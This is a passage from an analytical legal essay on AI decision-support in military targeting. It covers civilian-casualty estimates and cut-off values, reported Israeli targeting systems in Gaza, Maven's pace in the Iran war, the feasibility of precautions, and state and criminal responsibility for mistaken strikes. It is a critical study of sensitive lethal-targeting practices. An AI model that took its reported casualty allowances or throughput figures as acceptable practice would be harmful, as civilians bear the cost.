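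It is unclear how accurate the estimates usually are. Marc Garlasco, a former US targeting officer who advises the Dutch organisation PAX, told Defense Daily that the Pentagon never checks expected deaths against actual ones, partly because it stopped ground investigations in 2015. A Pentagon spokesman answered that it is generally impractical to isolate how much one tool reduces civilian casualties, because so many factors affect them. That is reasonable, but the Pentagon does not need to isolate a tool's effect to find out whether forecasts are too low. It only has to compare them with what happened, which Larry Lewis, who worked on a civilian casualty study for the Joint Staff, says is both practical and necessary.

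### What AI can add

US forces have already automated much of the arithmetic used to estimate civilian harm. Their current program, the Digital Imagery Exploitation Engine, incorporates an older estimation tool. New analysts still learn the estimation method first, and the Joint Targeting School gives them a one-hour introduction to the automated version after their exams.

AI could help more with the information that goes into this judgement. Vision software might identify building materials or detect that a family has moved into an empty house. Phone data could replace a general population density table with an estimate of who is in the area on a given afternoon. Garlasco used old census figures when he worked on targets in Iraq in 2003, and has since helped a US university develop tools that make such estimates from phone data.

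Software estimates of how many people are in a house can mislead attackers. Israeli officers told +972 that in Gaza, software took the number of people who had lived in a house before the war and reduced it by the share of the neighbourhood that had left. If half the neighbourhood had gone, a house with ten residents counted as five people. The officers said the army no longer watched each house to check, and one recalled bombing a home without knowing that several families were sheltering there together.

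Even if the neighbourhood figure was correct, it was probably too low for the houses that the army bombed. Officers often timed attacks using alerts from "Where's Daddy?" that a suspect had come home. A man is more likely to go home to a house where his family still lives than to an empty one, so these houses were not a random sample of the neighbourhood.

A single number also does not show how uncertain the forecast is. If there is a 10 per cent chance that 30 people are sheltering in a basement, and otherwise nobody is there, the average is three deaths. A planner could get the same figure for a house where three people are certainly at home. In the first case, a commander might reasonably wait an hour for a drone to check whether the basement is empty, but a commander who saw only the average would not know there was a reason to wait.

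### The casualty cut-off value

A non-combatant casualty cut-off value is the number of expected civilian casualties above which a strike needs approval from a higher authority. Under the 2015 instruction, a strike whose estimate exceeded the cut-off at every available time went to the Secretary of Defense or the President, unless they had delegated the decision. If only the night-time estimate was too high, analysts could restrict the attack to daytime. With a cut-off of five, a commander could approve the strike beside the flats by day, when the estimate is three, but would need higher approval to attack at night.

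Peter Gersten, a retired US Air Force colonel, traces the cut-off to the first day of the war in Afghanistan in October 2001. He told Defense Daily that a drone had found the Taliban leader Mullah Omar, but a military lawyer stopped the strike because four unidentified people were standing near him. Commanders then wanted a number agreed in advance to end such arguments, so by his account the cut-off was meant to allow strikes at least as much as to stop them. The limit was 30 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and zero for most targets for much of the Obama administration.

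The cut-off differs from the legal test because it leaves out the military advantage. Suppose planners expect each of two strikes to kill five civilians. One would destroy the only shells available to guns that are bombarding a city, and the other a few spare tyres for army trucks. The first may well be lawful and the second almost certainly isn't, but under a cut-off of five neither goes to a higher authority. A strike expected to kill 12 civilians would exceed the cut-off, but it might be lawful if it ended the bombardment. David Deptula, a retired US general, says the limit of zero went far beyond what the law requires and gave Islamic State more time to commit atrocities.

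A cut-off for each strike also doesn't limit the total number of deaths. If an army carries out 100 strikes, each expected to kill three civilians, it should expect 300 deaths. Under a cut-off of five, none of these strikes goes to a higher authority. Each might be lawful, since the proportionality rule applies to individual attacks, but nobody has had to decide whether to accept 300 deaths. If the true average is six, 600 civilians die, and accurate estimates would have sent every strike to a higher authority.

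How strict referral is also depends on the person who receives the request. Gersten recalled waking General Lloyd Austin, then head of Central Command, to ask for a limit of 15, and said that Austin left the decision to him "100 times out of 100". Having to make that call may still have discouraged officers from proposing poorly justified strikes.

The Pentagon removed cut-off values from its doctrine in 2018. A spokesman told Defense Daily that it had not found them "effective or useful". The current course syllabus does not mention them.

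### The numbers reported in Gaza

The officers who spoke to +972 said that, early in the war, the army allowed them to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians for each low-ranking suspect whom Lavender had marked. They said it had several times authorised killing more than 100 civilians when the target was a battalion or brigade commander. In December 2024 the *New York Times*, which interviewed more than 100 soldiers and officials, reported that an order of 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers risk up to 20 civilians in each strike. Another order limited the total number of civilians that strikes could endanger to 500 a day, but the army lifted this limit two days later.

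The Israeli military acknowledged to the *New York Times* that it had changed its rules of engagement after the Hamas attack, but said its forces had consistently used lawful means and methods. It had earlier told the *Guardian* that it assesses each target individually, not by category, and does not attack when the harm would be excessive.

The two investigations give similar figures, and the military's acknowledgement makes them hard to dismiss entirely. The remaining dispute is about how officers used them. If 20 was a ceiling and someone still weighed each strike below it, the order did not replace the legal test, although it allowed far more harm than the usual American limit of zero in the campaign against Islamic State. If officers treated any number up to 20 as permission, they had stopped applying the test. The +972 account suggests they treated it as permission, because it describes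 an allowance for a whole class of low-ranking men, and killing one of them at home would often bring little military advantage.

### Does counting displace judgement?

*Proportionality under Pressure* (Dorsey, 2025) places AI decision-support systems (AI-DSS) in a longer trend towards turning legal and ethical judgements into numerical thresholds and statistical models. Casualty estimates and cut-off values are also part of this trend. During the Vietnam War, US forces used a computerised system to score how far they had pacified each hamlet, and the scores missed much of what was happening there. Dorsey acknowledges that AI-DSS can help protect civilians, but warns that their speed and scale could reduce proportionality to arithmetic and strengthen an illusion of precision.

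A casualty estimate could replace legal judgment without anyone intending it to. If the estimate is three civilian deaths and the limit is five, a tired officer may assume that the harm is not excessive. He may then stop looking for a way to avoid killing any civilians, although the duty to minimise harm applies just as much below the limit. The estimate can also anchor his judgment, so that he gives too little weight to news of a second family in the building. Planners may also stop discussing harms that are difficult to count, such as trauma or the loss of a livelihood.

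The 2015 instruction contains a small example of this. It tells staff to answer five questions before any attack, and the last is whether the harm is excessive in relation to the advantage and whether they must refer the decision upward. The appendix on casualty estimates repeats this question but keeps only the part about referral. The appendix does restate the proportionality rule a few lines later, and elsewhere the Joint Chiefs of Staff warn against mistaking the estimates for "ground truth". Still, an analyst who works from the appendix could easily see the cut-off as the final question.

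Dorsey argues from history, psychology and law rather than from measurements of what commanders decide with and without such tools. The Israeli experiments offer some evidence against a simple version of this argument, in which seeing a number on a screen stops people caring about the deaths. Participants distrusted the AI especially when the expected collateral damage was high. The experiments did not test what happens after months of using the same threshold.

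### Could software do the weighing?

A program that decides whether harm is excessive needs some rule for trading deaths against advantage. In its simplest form, the rule would be:

attack if expected civilian deaths ≤ k × military advantage

Someone has to score the advantage and choose k, the number of deaths that one unit of advantage can justify. Vestner expects armies to give military advantage a numerical value as they adopt AI, and points to existing systems that assess the military significance of enemy threats. A good score might predict how many days the loss of the warehouse would stop the guns from firing. But an engineer cannot determine by measurement how many neighbours it is acceptable to kill for each of those days. Whoever sets k makes that value judgement in advance, without knowing anything about the strikes it will apply to.

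Engineers could avoid choosing k by training a model on past decisions. The model would then learn what commanders had approved, which may differ from what the law allowed. If an army had spent a year approving strikes that were too destructive, the model would classify similar strikes as proportionate, and it would score well when engineers tested it against the army's records.

Woodcock, who wrote with Dorsey on the value of friction, objects to any software that recommends whether an attack is proportionate. In Woodcock's view, commanders and legal advisers exercise human agency together when they interpret a rule, apply it to the facts and give reasons that others in their profession can accept or reject. The legal standard of what a reasonable military commander would have decided gets its meaning from this shared practice. Predicting from correlations in past data is a different activity,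 even if it gives the same answer. Woodcock adds that a machine has no life to lose and cannot grasp the value of a person's life.

Software's reliance on past data is not a decisive objection by itself, since commanders also learn from past cases and a model can take in a great deal of context. A machine's inability to value life would probably matter little to the family in the flats if its advice saved them. The objection about reasons is harder to answer. If a lawyer asks why five deaths were acceptable, a commander can explain what the strike was meant to achieve and why it could not wait, and the lawyer can dispute that explanation. If the commander can say only that the system rated the strike proportionate, the lawyer has nothing to dispute except the software.

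Woodcock also worries about software that only supplies information. A count of civilians near the warehouse may depend on a model's guess about which of the men there are fighters, even though it looks like a plain fact. If the model wrongly classes four men as fighters, the commander will weigh the harm using a civilian count that is four too low. Commanders therefore need to understand how the software produced the count at least well enough to question it.

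### The case for better numbers

Commanders relied on numbers long before AI, and deciding without them is also risky. According to Gersten, proportionality before 2001 was "largely a judgment call", sometimes made by a pilot or a tank crew. Such a judgement may be wise, but outsiders can hardly check it. Investigators can compare a written estimate with the death toll.

Mosul is a difficult case for the view that numbers are the main threat to judgement. The general there lacked a realistic count of the people inside, and according to the investigating officer, having one would have changed his decision. Chris Woods, then director of Airwars, told Defense Daily that lower cut-offs lead to less civilian harm, and that commanders who fight from the air need such checks because they are isolated from the people below. That link may partly reflect the intensity of the fighting, since commanders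 are likely to ask for higher cut-offs in the hardest battles. Sarah Holewinski of Human Rights Watch argued that a cut-off at least forces people to discuss what level of harm is acceptable.

Better estimates can help the attacker too. As another Defense Daily article explains, correcting a model that overestimates casualties would give US forces more freedom to act, while correcting one that underestimates them would reduce harm.

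### Which uses survive both arguments?

Forecasting who is in a building is a good use of AI if the army checks the forecasts against what happened and gives the commander a range. A commander who reads "probably nobody, but possibly 30" has more reason to check the basement again than one who reads "3". The commander could also write down what the strike should achieve before seeing the estimate, to reduce the temptation to describe the military advantage as large enough to justify the expected harm.

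Software can also search for less harmful ways to destroy the same target, which doesn't require weighing lives against military advantage. If two plans would destroy the warehouse equally well, and one is expected to kill three civilians and the other none, the program can rank the second higher without judging whether three deaths would be excessive. If the safer plan is also less likely to destroy the shells, the program can't rank the two this way and should show the commander both.

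A cut-off for expected civilian deaths is defensible if it only triggers a warning and an estimate below it never counts as permission to strike. The same software could also add up expected deaths across strikes and alert a senior commander when the total reached a set figure. The alert would draw attention to cases where a hundred strikes each fell below the cut-off but together were expected to kill many civilians.

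Dorsey's and Woodcock's arguments both rule out software that labels a strike "proportionate", as well as a fixed allowance of civilian deaths for each rank of fighter. The case for better numbers doesn't support either practice, because it concerns forecasts that someone can check. Having a language model write the commander's reasons is a less obvious mistake, because even a well-argued text would no longer be evidence that anyone had weighed the deaths.

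## Does faster targeting change how much care is required?

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I requires attackers to take feasible precautions but sets no minimum time for checking a target. What is feasible depends partly on how much time the attacker has. An army that uses an AI decision-support system (AI-DSS) to strike far more targets in a day might therefore argue that it had no time to find out what was in a warehouse it hit. The strength of that argument depends on how much time was available and who set the limit.

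### How much time is there for each target?

Mimran estimated that 20 Israeli officers might have produced 50 to 100 targets in 300 days before the Gospel, as reported by WYSU (2023), a US public radio station. That is 60 to 120 officer-days per target. He thought that the Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 targets in 10 to 12 days. The figures are not quite comparable, because officers have already worked on the targets they produce but may not have looked at those a system suggests. Still, Ynetnews' *Seek and destroy* reports that the Israeli army's Target Directorate was producing about 150 targets a day during the war. At 60 officer-days per target, that rate would have required 9,000 officers.

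Accounts of the Iran war disagree about the number of targets. Woodcock and Dorsey put it at about 5,000 in 96 hours, but the official US counts are much lower. Admiral Cooper reported nearly 2,000 targets in under 100 hours, according to CSIS's *$3.7 Billion*, an estimate of the campaign's cost. The Justice Department gave a similar total in a June court filing defending the gas turbines at an xAI data centre, according to L'Orient Today's *Elon Musk's Grok was used in strikes on Iran* (2026). Central Command's announced total of 5,000 covered the first ten days, according to Mobility Engineering Technology's *Central Command Claims Strikes on 5,000 Targets in Operation Epic Fury*.

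The higher figure may come from the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Over 5,000 Munitions Shot in the First 96 Hours* (2026), which counted 5,197 munitions across the whole coalition, including interceptors fired at Iranian missiles and drones. Alternatively, the 5,000 may include targets that Israel struck.

Probasco wrote that US army leaders want units to make 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour, "choosing and dismissing targets". The head of the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency repeated that aim in May 2025, according to Breaking Defense's *AI 'unchained'* (2025). People often describe it as 1,000 targets an hour. Katrina Manson, a journalist who wrote a book on Project Maven, told GZERO Media (2026) that the Maven Smart System could process about 1,000 targets a day before it had language models and 5,000 a day with them.

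The table divides the time among 20 reviewers who never take a break. The team that used Maven in the Army's exercises was about that size, but Central Command's staff was probably larger.

| Reported pace | One target every | Time per target with 20 reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Iran, first 24 hours: 1,000 US targets | 86 seconds | 29 minutes |
| Iran, first 96 hours: 2,000 US targets | 173 seconds | 58 minutes |
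| Iran, the disputed 5,000 targets in 96 hours | 69 seconds | 23 minutes |
| Maven's reported capacity: 5,000 a day | 17 seconds | 6 minutes |
| The Army's aim: 1,000 decisions an hour | 3.6 seconds | 72 seconds |

These averages leave out any checks that staff made before the day of a strike. The first day's targets in Iran came from Central Command's long-standing list, according to CSIS's *Assessing the Air Campaign After Three Weeks*. IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes* quotes General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, as saying that the strikes followed "months and in some cases years of deliberate planning". If 20 people had spent six months of ordinary working days on 1,000 targets, they would have had about 21 hours for each. But a target can be on a list for a long time without anyone using that time to check it, as the Minab school showed.

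Some decisions also take much less time than others. If a team dismissed 900 of its 1,000 candidates in ten seconds each, it would have more than ten minutes for each of the other 100.

The averages are more worrying for targets that appear during the fighting. By 8 April, US forces had struck more than 13,000 targets, more than 4,000 of them dynamic, according to Caine's figures in LatestLY. That is roughly 100 dynamic targets a day, and for many of them staff would have had no thick folder to rely on. CSIS found that the overall pace slowed to 300 to 500 targets a day after the tenth day because aircraft needed maintenance and crews needed rest, and probably also because staff had worked through the original list and new targets take time to identify and validate.

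It is unclear how much of the speed came from AI. CSIS calls the first day's 1,000 targets a tenfold increase over what was possible before Maven. But Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) reports that Cooper described the operation as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003. If both comparisons use the same measure, a force without Maven managed about half as much in 2003, though with a far larger targeting staff.

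### Haste that the attacker chose

Suppose enemy guns are shelling a platoon, and a drone finds what looks like the truck that supplies them. The platoon's commander has a few minutes to decide, and more people may die with each one. The commander should still use the drone's camera and ask headquarters what it knows, but the law does not require an hour's search of business registers. Now suppose a general staff plans to open a war next month by destroying 1,000 buildings. An officer on the first morning may be just as rushed as the platoon's commander, but only because the officer's own side set the timetable.

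Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026), a briefing for UN talks that June, argues that an army cannot cite a lack of time to justify skipping precautions if its own choice of an AI-enabled method shortened the time for verification. The briefing accepts that what is feasible depends on the circumstances, but says the word is "not infinitely elastic".

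The treaty does not expressly say that attackers must take the same care when they create their own time pressure. The usual definition of feasible precautions refers to all the circumstances at the time, including military ones, which read literally could include the attacker's own schedule. On that reading, an attacker could escape the duty to verify targets by scheduling enough strikes for the same morning. Article 57 also binds those who plan an attack as well as those who decide on it. Planners decide how many targets to hit and when, so their duty begins before the time pressure does.

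There is a serious military case for striking fast at the start of a war, because an enemy that survives the first day can hide its launchers and use them. In the Iran war, daily Iranian missile attacks fell by about 90 per cent after the fifth day and drone attacks by about 83 per cent, according to the Foreign Policy Research Institute. CSIS links the decline to the strikes on missiles, factories and launchers. A launcher that US forces left for later might have fired before they struck it. IHL applies equally to both sides whoever started the war, so that danger counted as a military consideration even though the United States and Israel began it.

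This argument is strong for a loaded launcher but weak for a building that would still be there, and in much the same use, three days later. It also explains only why the strikes had to come close together. The need for surprise might prevent an attacker from flying drones over each building beforehand, but analysts could still look at recent satellite images. If each of 1,000 targets needed an hour's check, 20 reviewers could finish in a little over six working days. A staff with months to prepare cannot plausibly call that unfeasible. If it ran out of time with 100 targets unchecked, it could strike the other 900 on the first day and leave the rest for later.

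Human Rights Watch is therefore right about planned attacks on fixed targets. Its rule is harder to apply once both sides are firing, because only some of the time pressure then results from the attacker's own choices, and the enemy imposes the rest.

### Could fast practice lower the standard?

Courts and investigators ask what a reasonable commander would have done, and they answer partly by looking at how commanders behave. Woodcock and Dorsey worry that if armies routinely approve targets at high speed, that pace will come to seem reasonable. A lawyer might then compare the 72 seconds an officer spent on the warehouse with colleagues' times instead of asking whether 72 seconds was enough. People might also accept more civilian deaths as honest mistakes. Human Rights Watch likewise warns that the standard of protection could gradually fall.

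Both describe a risk that the legal standard will fall, but neither shows that it already has. A common practice can still be unreasonable, as it may be when every officer in a headquarters skips the same easy check. A customary rule also changes only if states accept the new practice as law. Still, the risk is greater here than in most areas of law, because armies keep most of their targeting records secret and few cases reach a judge. An army can limit the risk by writing down, before a campaign begins, the checks that each kind of target needs. Investigators can then compare an officer's conduct with those checks instead of only with the army's own habits.

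### Constant care

The duty of constant care applies to military operations as a whole, so it covers decisions that aren't about a particular target, such as how many targets to strike in a day, how many reviewers to employ and how often to update the database. Lawyers disagree about how much the duty adds to the more specific precautions. At the least, the duty makes it hard for a headquarters to blame the last officer in the chain for rushing if it raised its output tenfold without adding reviewers.

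Software can make constant care easier by continuously comparing images of every target on a list. People still have to monitor the software. Probasco describes how soldiers using Maven noticed that an algorithm performed worse as the weather changed, and worked with the developers to improve it. They could do so because the team built, tested and revised the system in 90-day cycles.

When an army updates its targeting software often, an error rate measured in spring may describe a version that nobody uses by autumn. Human Rights Watch argues that the duties in Article 57 presuppose that an attacker can foresee how its systems will perform, and that armies are adopting AI faster than they can test it. If each update brings a shorter review and no new test, the duty of constant care gets harder to meet with every version.

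### Choosing weapons and tactics

The duty to take precautions in choosing the means and methods of attack covers the weapon, aim point, direction and timing. Speed helps planners meet this duty, because software could compare 200 options for the warehouse in the time a planner once needed to work out two. It might find that a small bomb dropped from the north in the early afternoon would destroy the shells and spare the flats. But the planner has to ask for that comparison, because ranking options by time to strike favours aircraft that are already overhead.

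A fast campaign can also remove options. If the plan requires every missile to land in the first hour, attackers cannot wait for the people across the road from a target to leave for work. Firing quickly depletes the stockpile too. The Foreign Policy Research Institute estimates that the coalition used 375 Tomahawk cruise missiles in the first 96 hours, and that replacing them would take 53 months at current production rates. The law requires only what is feasible, so a commander who has run out of the most suitable weapon does not have to use it. But if the remaining weapons would cause excessive harm, the commander may have to wait, attack another way, or leave the target alone.

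A shortage of expensive missiles does not necessarily endanger civilians. After the first days, US forces mostly switched to guided bombs that cost less than $100,000 each, compared with about $3.5 million for a long-range missile. Aircraft usually drop these bombs much closer to the target, so less time passes between the last look at the target and the explosion.

### Cancelling or suspending an attack

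The duty to cancel or suspend an attack begins when it "becomes apparent" that the strike would be unlawful. To fulfill this duty, someone needs up-to-date information, the authority to stop the attack and enough time to act.

One common failure is that a target changes after it has been checked, and a shorter process makes this less likely. In the Army's first exercise with Maven's targeting tools in 2020, passing a target to the weapon took 743 minutes (about 12 hours), and by 2024 it took less than one minute, according to Army Times' *This system may allow small Army teams to probe 1,000 targets*. A family is much less likely to move into a warehouse in one minute than in 12 hours. *Beyond Targeting* (Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco, 2026) suggests that AI could also shorten the 72 hours that US forces take to plan a day's air sorties. If planning took 12 hours, pilots could take off with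 intelligence up to 60 hours more recent. But human reviewers, who now reportedly go over planned targets in the last 24 to 48 hours, would have to do so within those 12 hours.

Large numbers of strikes make cancellation harder. Suppose an army strikes 1,000 targets in 24 hours and wants someone to watch each one for the 30 minutes before the strike. On average, it would need 21 video feeds and at least 21 people watching at once. A large headquarters could find the people, but probably not all the drones, at least on the first day against an enemy with working air defences. Iran had shot down 11 US Reaper drones by 10 March. At 1,000 strikes an hour, the same precaution would need 500 feeds.

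Software could watch many feeds and alert a person when a bus stops outside the target. If nobody reads the alert because 40 others arrived in the same minute, the army could argue that no person knew about the bus, so its presence had not become apparent in the legal sense. This defence is weak if the army designed the alert screen and chose the number of staff. The law is better read as requiring an attacker to take reasonable steps to notice what its sensors detect, since otherwise it could reduce its obligations by employing fewer people to look.

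Whether an attack can be called off after launch also depends on the weapon. A cruise missile can be in the air for an hour or more, and recent versions of the Tomahawk can receive new instructions in flight. An order to turn back helps only if someone is still checking the target after launch, and a team that has moved on to the next 50 targets may not be doing so.

### Warnings

AI can make advance warnings to civilians more precise. It could identify which phones are near the warehouse, translate a message into several languages and use phone data to estimate how many people have left. That estimate would miss anyone without a phone, including most small children.

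A warning also needs time to work. If software cuts the interval between finding a target and striking it to ten minutes, a message to nearby flats gives an elderly resident on the fifth floor little chance to leave. The army could wait longer but may not want to if it values the system for its speed. The need for surprise can be a good reason not to warn, since a warning lets a crew drive a launcher away or the enemy remove shells from a warehouse. That reason hardly applies to a bridge or a bunker, so the attacker has to judge each target individually. Article 57 excuses the attacker from giving a warning only when circumstances do not permit one, and a general rule that fast operations leave no time would extend that exception to all of them.

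An army that issues many warnings in a short time can contradict itself, for example by telling some people to move to a street that it has told others to leave. Software might prevent this by checking all the warnings against the whole strike plan. Civilians who stay after a warning are still civilians, so an army that uses software to estimate who has left must not treat those who remain as fighters or leave them out of its proportionality assessment.

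### Must an attacker use AI if it would help?

Supporters of AI targeting can use most of this argument for their own side. Delay also kills civilians when the target is a launcher aimed at a city. Most of those 743 minutes were presumably spent moving data between systems rather than exercising care. A commander could use half an hour of the time saved to recheck the target and still strike almost 12 hours sooner.

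Drew Cukor's estimate that analysts once spent 97 per cent of their time gathering data illustrates the same point. In a 40-hour week, that leaves 72 minutes for analysis. An analyst with four targets a week would have 18 minutes to think about each. If software cut data gathering to half her week, she would have five hours for each. But if her superiors responded by giving her 67 targets, she would be back to 18 minutes.

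The same reasoning leads easily to a duty to use AI. Article 57 requires all feasible precautions. If an army has a program that reliably finds schools that outdated records still label as military sites, and running it takes minutes, then running it is a feasible precaution and failing to do so is a breach. Michael Schmitt has suggested that failing to use an AI-DSS might sometimes violate the law for this reason. In a similar debate about precision-guided bombs, lawyers usually conclude that no army has to own them or use only them, but an army that has them to spare may be obliged to use one in a crowded street.

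That reasoning is sound only if three conditions hold. The army must already have the system or be able to get it in time, because Article 57 does not clearly require anyone to buy new technology. The system must have performed well in conditions like those of the attack, compared with what staff would otherwise have done. Reviewers must also have the time and authority to act on what it finds.

The time saved must also go into checking, and the evidence on whether it does is discouraging. The Army's exercises showed that Maven reduces the number of staff needed, but they did not show that anyone checked each target more thoroughly. Manson told GZERO Media that the process now moves so fast that the ability to verify or cross-check is eroding. This is a journalist's judgement, but she has interviewed many of the people who built and used Maven. Maven can speed up decisions without loss of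 rigour, as CSIS maintains, but only if commanders limit the number of targets to what their reviewers can check.

Suppose a headquarters runs an image comparison on 1,000 fixed targets before a war, and the program flags 50 changes. Each change takes two hours to investigate, so 20 reviewers could check them all in five hours. If ten of the 50 turned out to be civilian buildings, the review would have prevented ten unlawful strikes. An attacker with months to plan would struggle to explain why it had not done this review.

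Such a duty would cover only particular uses of AI. An army obliged to use AI to compare images of the warehouse would not also have to let software nominate it as a target, rank it or recommend the bomb. Human Rights Watch wants an immediate moratorium on AI systems as the basis for targeting decisions, and an army could arguably comply while still using AI to compare images of every building it had decided by other means to attack.

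## Who is responsible when a recommended strike is unlawful?

Suppose an army bombs Karim, the electrician whom software rated 88 out of 100, after an officer approved his name from a list. The officer knew from an earlier check that about one name in ten was wrong and had a free afternoon to look into Karim's case, but did not do so. Karim's death raises three legal questions that public debate often treats as one: whether the state broke the law, whether anyone committed a crime, and whether the company that supplied the software assisted in a crime. A state can be responsible for a strike even if nobody committed a crime, but a company's staff can normally be accomplices only if somebody did.

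### When the state must answer

The rules on state responsibility come mainly from articles that the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2001. A state is responsible when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Attribution is easy in Karim's case because an army is an organ of the state. What its officers do on duty counts as the state's conduct, even if they disobey orders. Pacholska (2022) adds in *Military Artificial Intelligence and the Principle of Distinction* that the officer's state of mind is in principle irrelevant. The officer breached the duty to verify by checking nothing, and the state is responsible for that breach whatever the software did.

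Under the articles, a private contractor's conduct counts as the state's if the contractor acts on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. A government that passes detections to an ally can also be responsible for assisting an unlawful attack if it knows the circumstances of the attack. This could matter to NATO members that share a targeting platform.

A state responsible for an unlawful strike owes full reparation, a principle that *“Mistakes” in War* (Hathaway and Khan, 2024) traces to a 1928 judgment about a factory at Chorzów, Poland. Reparation means restoring what can be restored, paying for the rest, and acknowledging the wrong. Karim's family would probably have to rely on their own government to bring the claim, and the International Court of Justice can hear it only if both states accept its jurisdiction. Governments often prefer to pay *ex gratia*, without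 admitting liability, as the United States agreed to do in 1996, when it settled on $61.8 million for Iranians killed on Flight 655.

### Is a reasonable mistake a breach?

Lawyers disagree about who is responsible when an army does everything feasible and still attacks civilians. Pacholska imagines a military base whose defensive system flags a group approaching after dark. They are villagers fleeing an attack, carrying machetes for protection. Sentries wrongly confirm that the group is hostile, the villagers ignore the warnings, and the commander authorises fire.

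On one view, attacking civilians by mistake breaches the rule of distinction, because Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on civilians without mentioning intent and uses the word "wilfully" only when it defines the corresponding crime. On the other view, "directing" an attack at civilians implies some intent, which is absent when the attacker makes an honest and reasonable mistake. Pacholska finds modest support for the second view. In 2005 a claims commission declined to hold Eritrea responsible for shelling damage in Ethiopia without evidence that it had targeted civilians or otherwise acted unlawfully. The UK High Court described distinction in 2017 as a ban on intentional attacks, and Israel, New Zealand and the United States also read intent into the rule. *Ex gratia* payments are little evidence for either view, since states also make them for obvious violations.

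If the second view is right, the villagers' families have no claim under this body of law. Pacholska accepts that this is a gap in responsibility but argues that it has nothing to do with AI, because the result would be the same if the sentries alone had made the mistake.

Karim's case is easier because the mistake was not reasonable. According to Hathaway and Khan, the lawyer Marko Milanovic argues that an honest but unreasonable mistake about a target inevitably breaches the duty to take precautions. He counts the 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade as such a mistake because feasible checks could have prevented it. The same reasoning applies to the Minab school, so the dispute over reasonable mistakes probably makes no difference there.

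A government might also argue that the wrong score was a technical error. Lawyers do not usually treat harm from a technical error, such as a jammed fin on a bomb, as a breach of IHL, and Pacholska asks whether faulty intelligence from AI counts as one. Karim's score does not fit the category well, because the software worked as designed and the army knew roughly how often it was wrong.

### What makes a breach a crime

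A breach of the laws of war is a war crime only if the person responsible had the required state of mind, and courts have differed on how strict that requirement is.

Under the Rome Statute, prosecutors at the International Criminal Court (ICC) normally have to prove intent and knowledge. A person knows a fact if they are aware of it, and intends a result if they mean to cause it or are aware that it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". A mistake of fact is a defence if it negates the required intent or knowledge, so Hathaway and Khan conclude that an honest belief that the victims were not civilians would lead to an acquittal, even if the belief was unreasonable. In 2007, ICC judges in the case of the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga interpreted intent to cover people who foresee a risk and accept it, but the court's appeals judges later rejected that reading.

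The UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia applied a lower standard. In 2003 it convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had shelled and sniped at civilians in Sarajevo, and held that recklessness was enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence was not. It relied on an ICRC commentary, which describes a reckless person as one who, "without being certain of a particular result, accepts the possibility of it happening". In a 2004 appeal by the Croat commander Tihomir Blaškić, the tribunal held that people who give an order are liable if they are aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow.

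Hathaway and Khan argue that recklessness remains the general standard in customary law. They attribute the ICC's higher bar to its role as a court of last resort, and the Rome Statute states that it does not limit other international law. Cox objects in *Recklessness, Intent, and War Crimes* (2021) that this position rests mainly on the decisions of international tribunals. Cox adds that states have the primary responsibility for trying such offences and that the tribunals' authority to shape custom is unsettled. The UN mission that found a war crime at Minab applied the lower standard, so its finding is open to the same objection.

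Even the lower standard does not cover every careless attack. In 2014, separatists shot down a Malaysian airliner over Ukraine. Kevin Jon Heller's *MH17 Should Be Framed as Murder, Not as a War Crime* (Opinio Juris, 2014) argued that people who honestly believed they were firing at a military transport were not aware of attacking civilians, even if the belief was grossly negligent. A Dutch court later convicted three men of murder, although it thought the crew had probably meant to hit a military aircraft. Soldiers in a regular army, unlike the separatists, can usually claim immunity from ordinary murder charges.

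### The officer who knew the error rate

The officer who approved the strike on Karim would probably be acquitted at the ICC, because someone who thinks there is a 90 per cent chance that a man is a fighter does not know that he is a civilian. A prosecutor would have a better argument if the officer approved many names in the same way. The table assumes that each name has an independent one-in-ten chance of being wrong.

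| Names approved without a check | Civilians expected among them | Chance that at least one is a civilian |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 10% |
| 10 | 1 | 65% |
| 50 | 5 | 99.5% |
| 100 | 10 | 99.997% |

After 100 approvals, the officer could hardly deny knowing that civilians would die in the ordinary course of events. The defence would reply that the crime concerns particular attacks, and that in each one the officer was aiming at a probable fighter. It could add that every general in a long war knows that some targets are misidentified, and that not all of these generals are war criminals.

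That reply has some force. The law professor Jens Ohlin similarly fears that if recklessness, or accepting a risk, counts as intent, every commander who foresees lawful collateral damage will be guilty of attacking civilians. Hathaway and Khan disagree and treat collateral damage as a separate issue. The situations do differ, because Karim is the object of the attack, unlike civilians who die in the flats beside a warehouse, and no military advantage can justify making a civilian the object of an attack. The general also differs from this officer if his staff tried to catch mistaken targets before the strikes.

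Under the Yugoslav tribunal's standard, the officer is much more likely to be convicted, because accepting a known one-in-ten chance of killing a civilian closely fits the commentary's description of recklessness. A conviction would still not be certain. The Galić judgment also required prosecutors, in cases of doubt, to show that a reasonable person could not have believed the victim was a combatant, and a defence lawyer would point to the score of 88. The judges in the Blaškić appeal held that awareness of just any risk, however low, is not enough for someone who gives an order, and no court has ruled on whether 10 per cent meets the required "substantial likelihood".

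Having a free afternoon to check the target may matter more than the size of the risk. In American criminal law, recklessness means consciously disregarding a substantial and unjustifiable risk. A one-in-ten risk is much harder to justify when there is time to check. Alex Whiting, a former ICC prosecutor, has described the typical reckless commander as one who had time to reflect but did not care whether the targets were military or civilian.

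Prosecutors have rarely charged anyone over a mistaken strike. In 1999 a NATO aircraft bombed a railway bridge at Grdelica, in Serbia, and hit a passenger train that the pilot had not expected. He then fired a second bomb, which also hit the train. The committee that reviewed the case for the Yugoslav tribunal's prosecutor was divided over whether the second shot was reckless, but agreed not to recommend an investigation. After an American gunship killed 42 people at a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the US military disciplined 16 people but charged none, reasoning that they had not known it was a hospital. Hathaway and Khan know of no US service member who has been held criminally responsible for a mistaken strike in the campaigns against terrorism.

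### The commander who allowed it

The officer's superiors may be more to blame. Under the Rome Statute, military commanders are liable for crimes by forces under their effective control if they knew or should have known of the crimes and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. Civilian leaders are liable only if they knew of the crimes or consciously disregarded information that clearly pointed to them.

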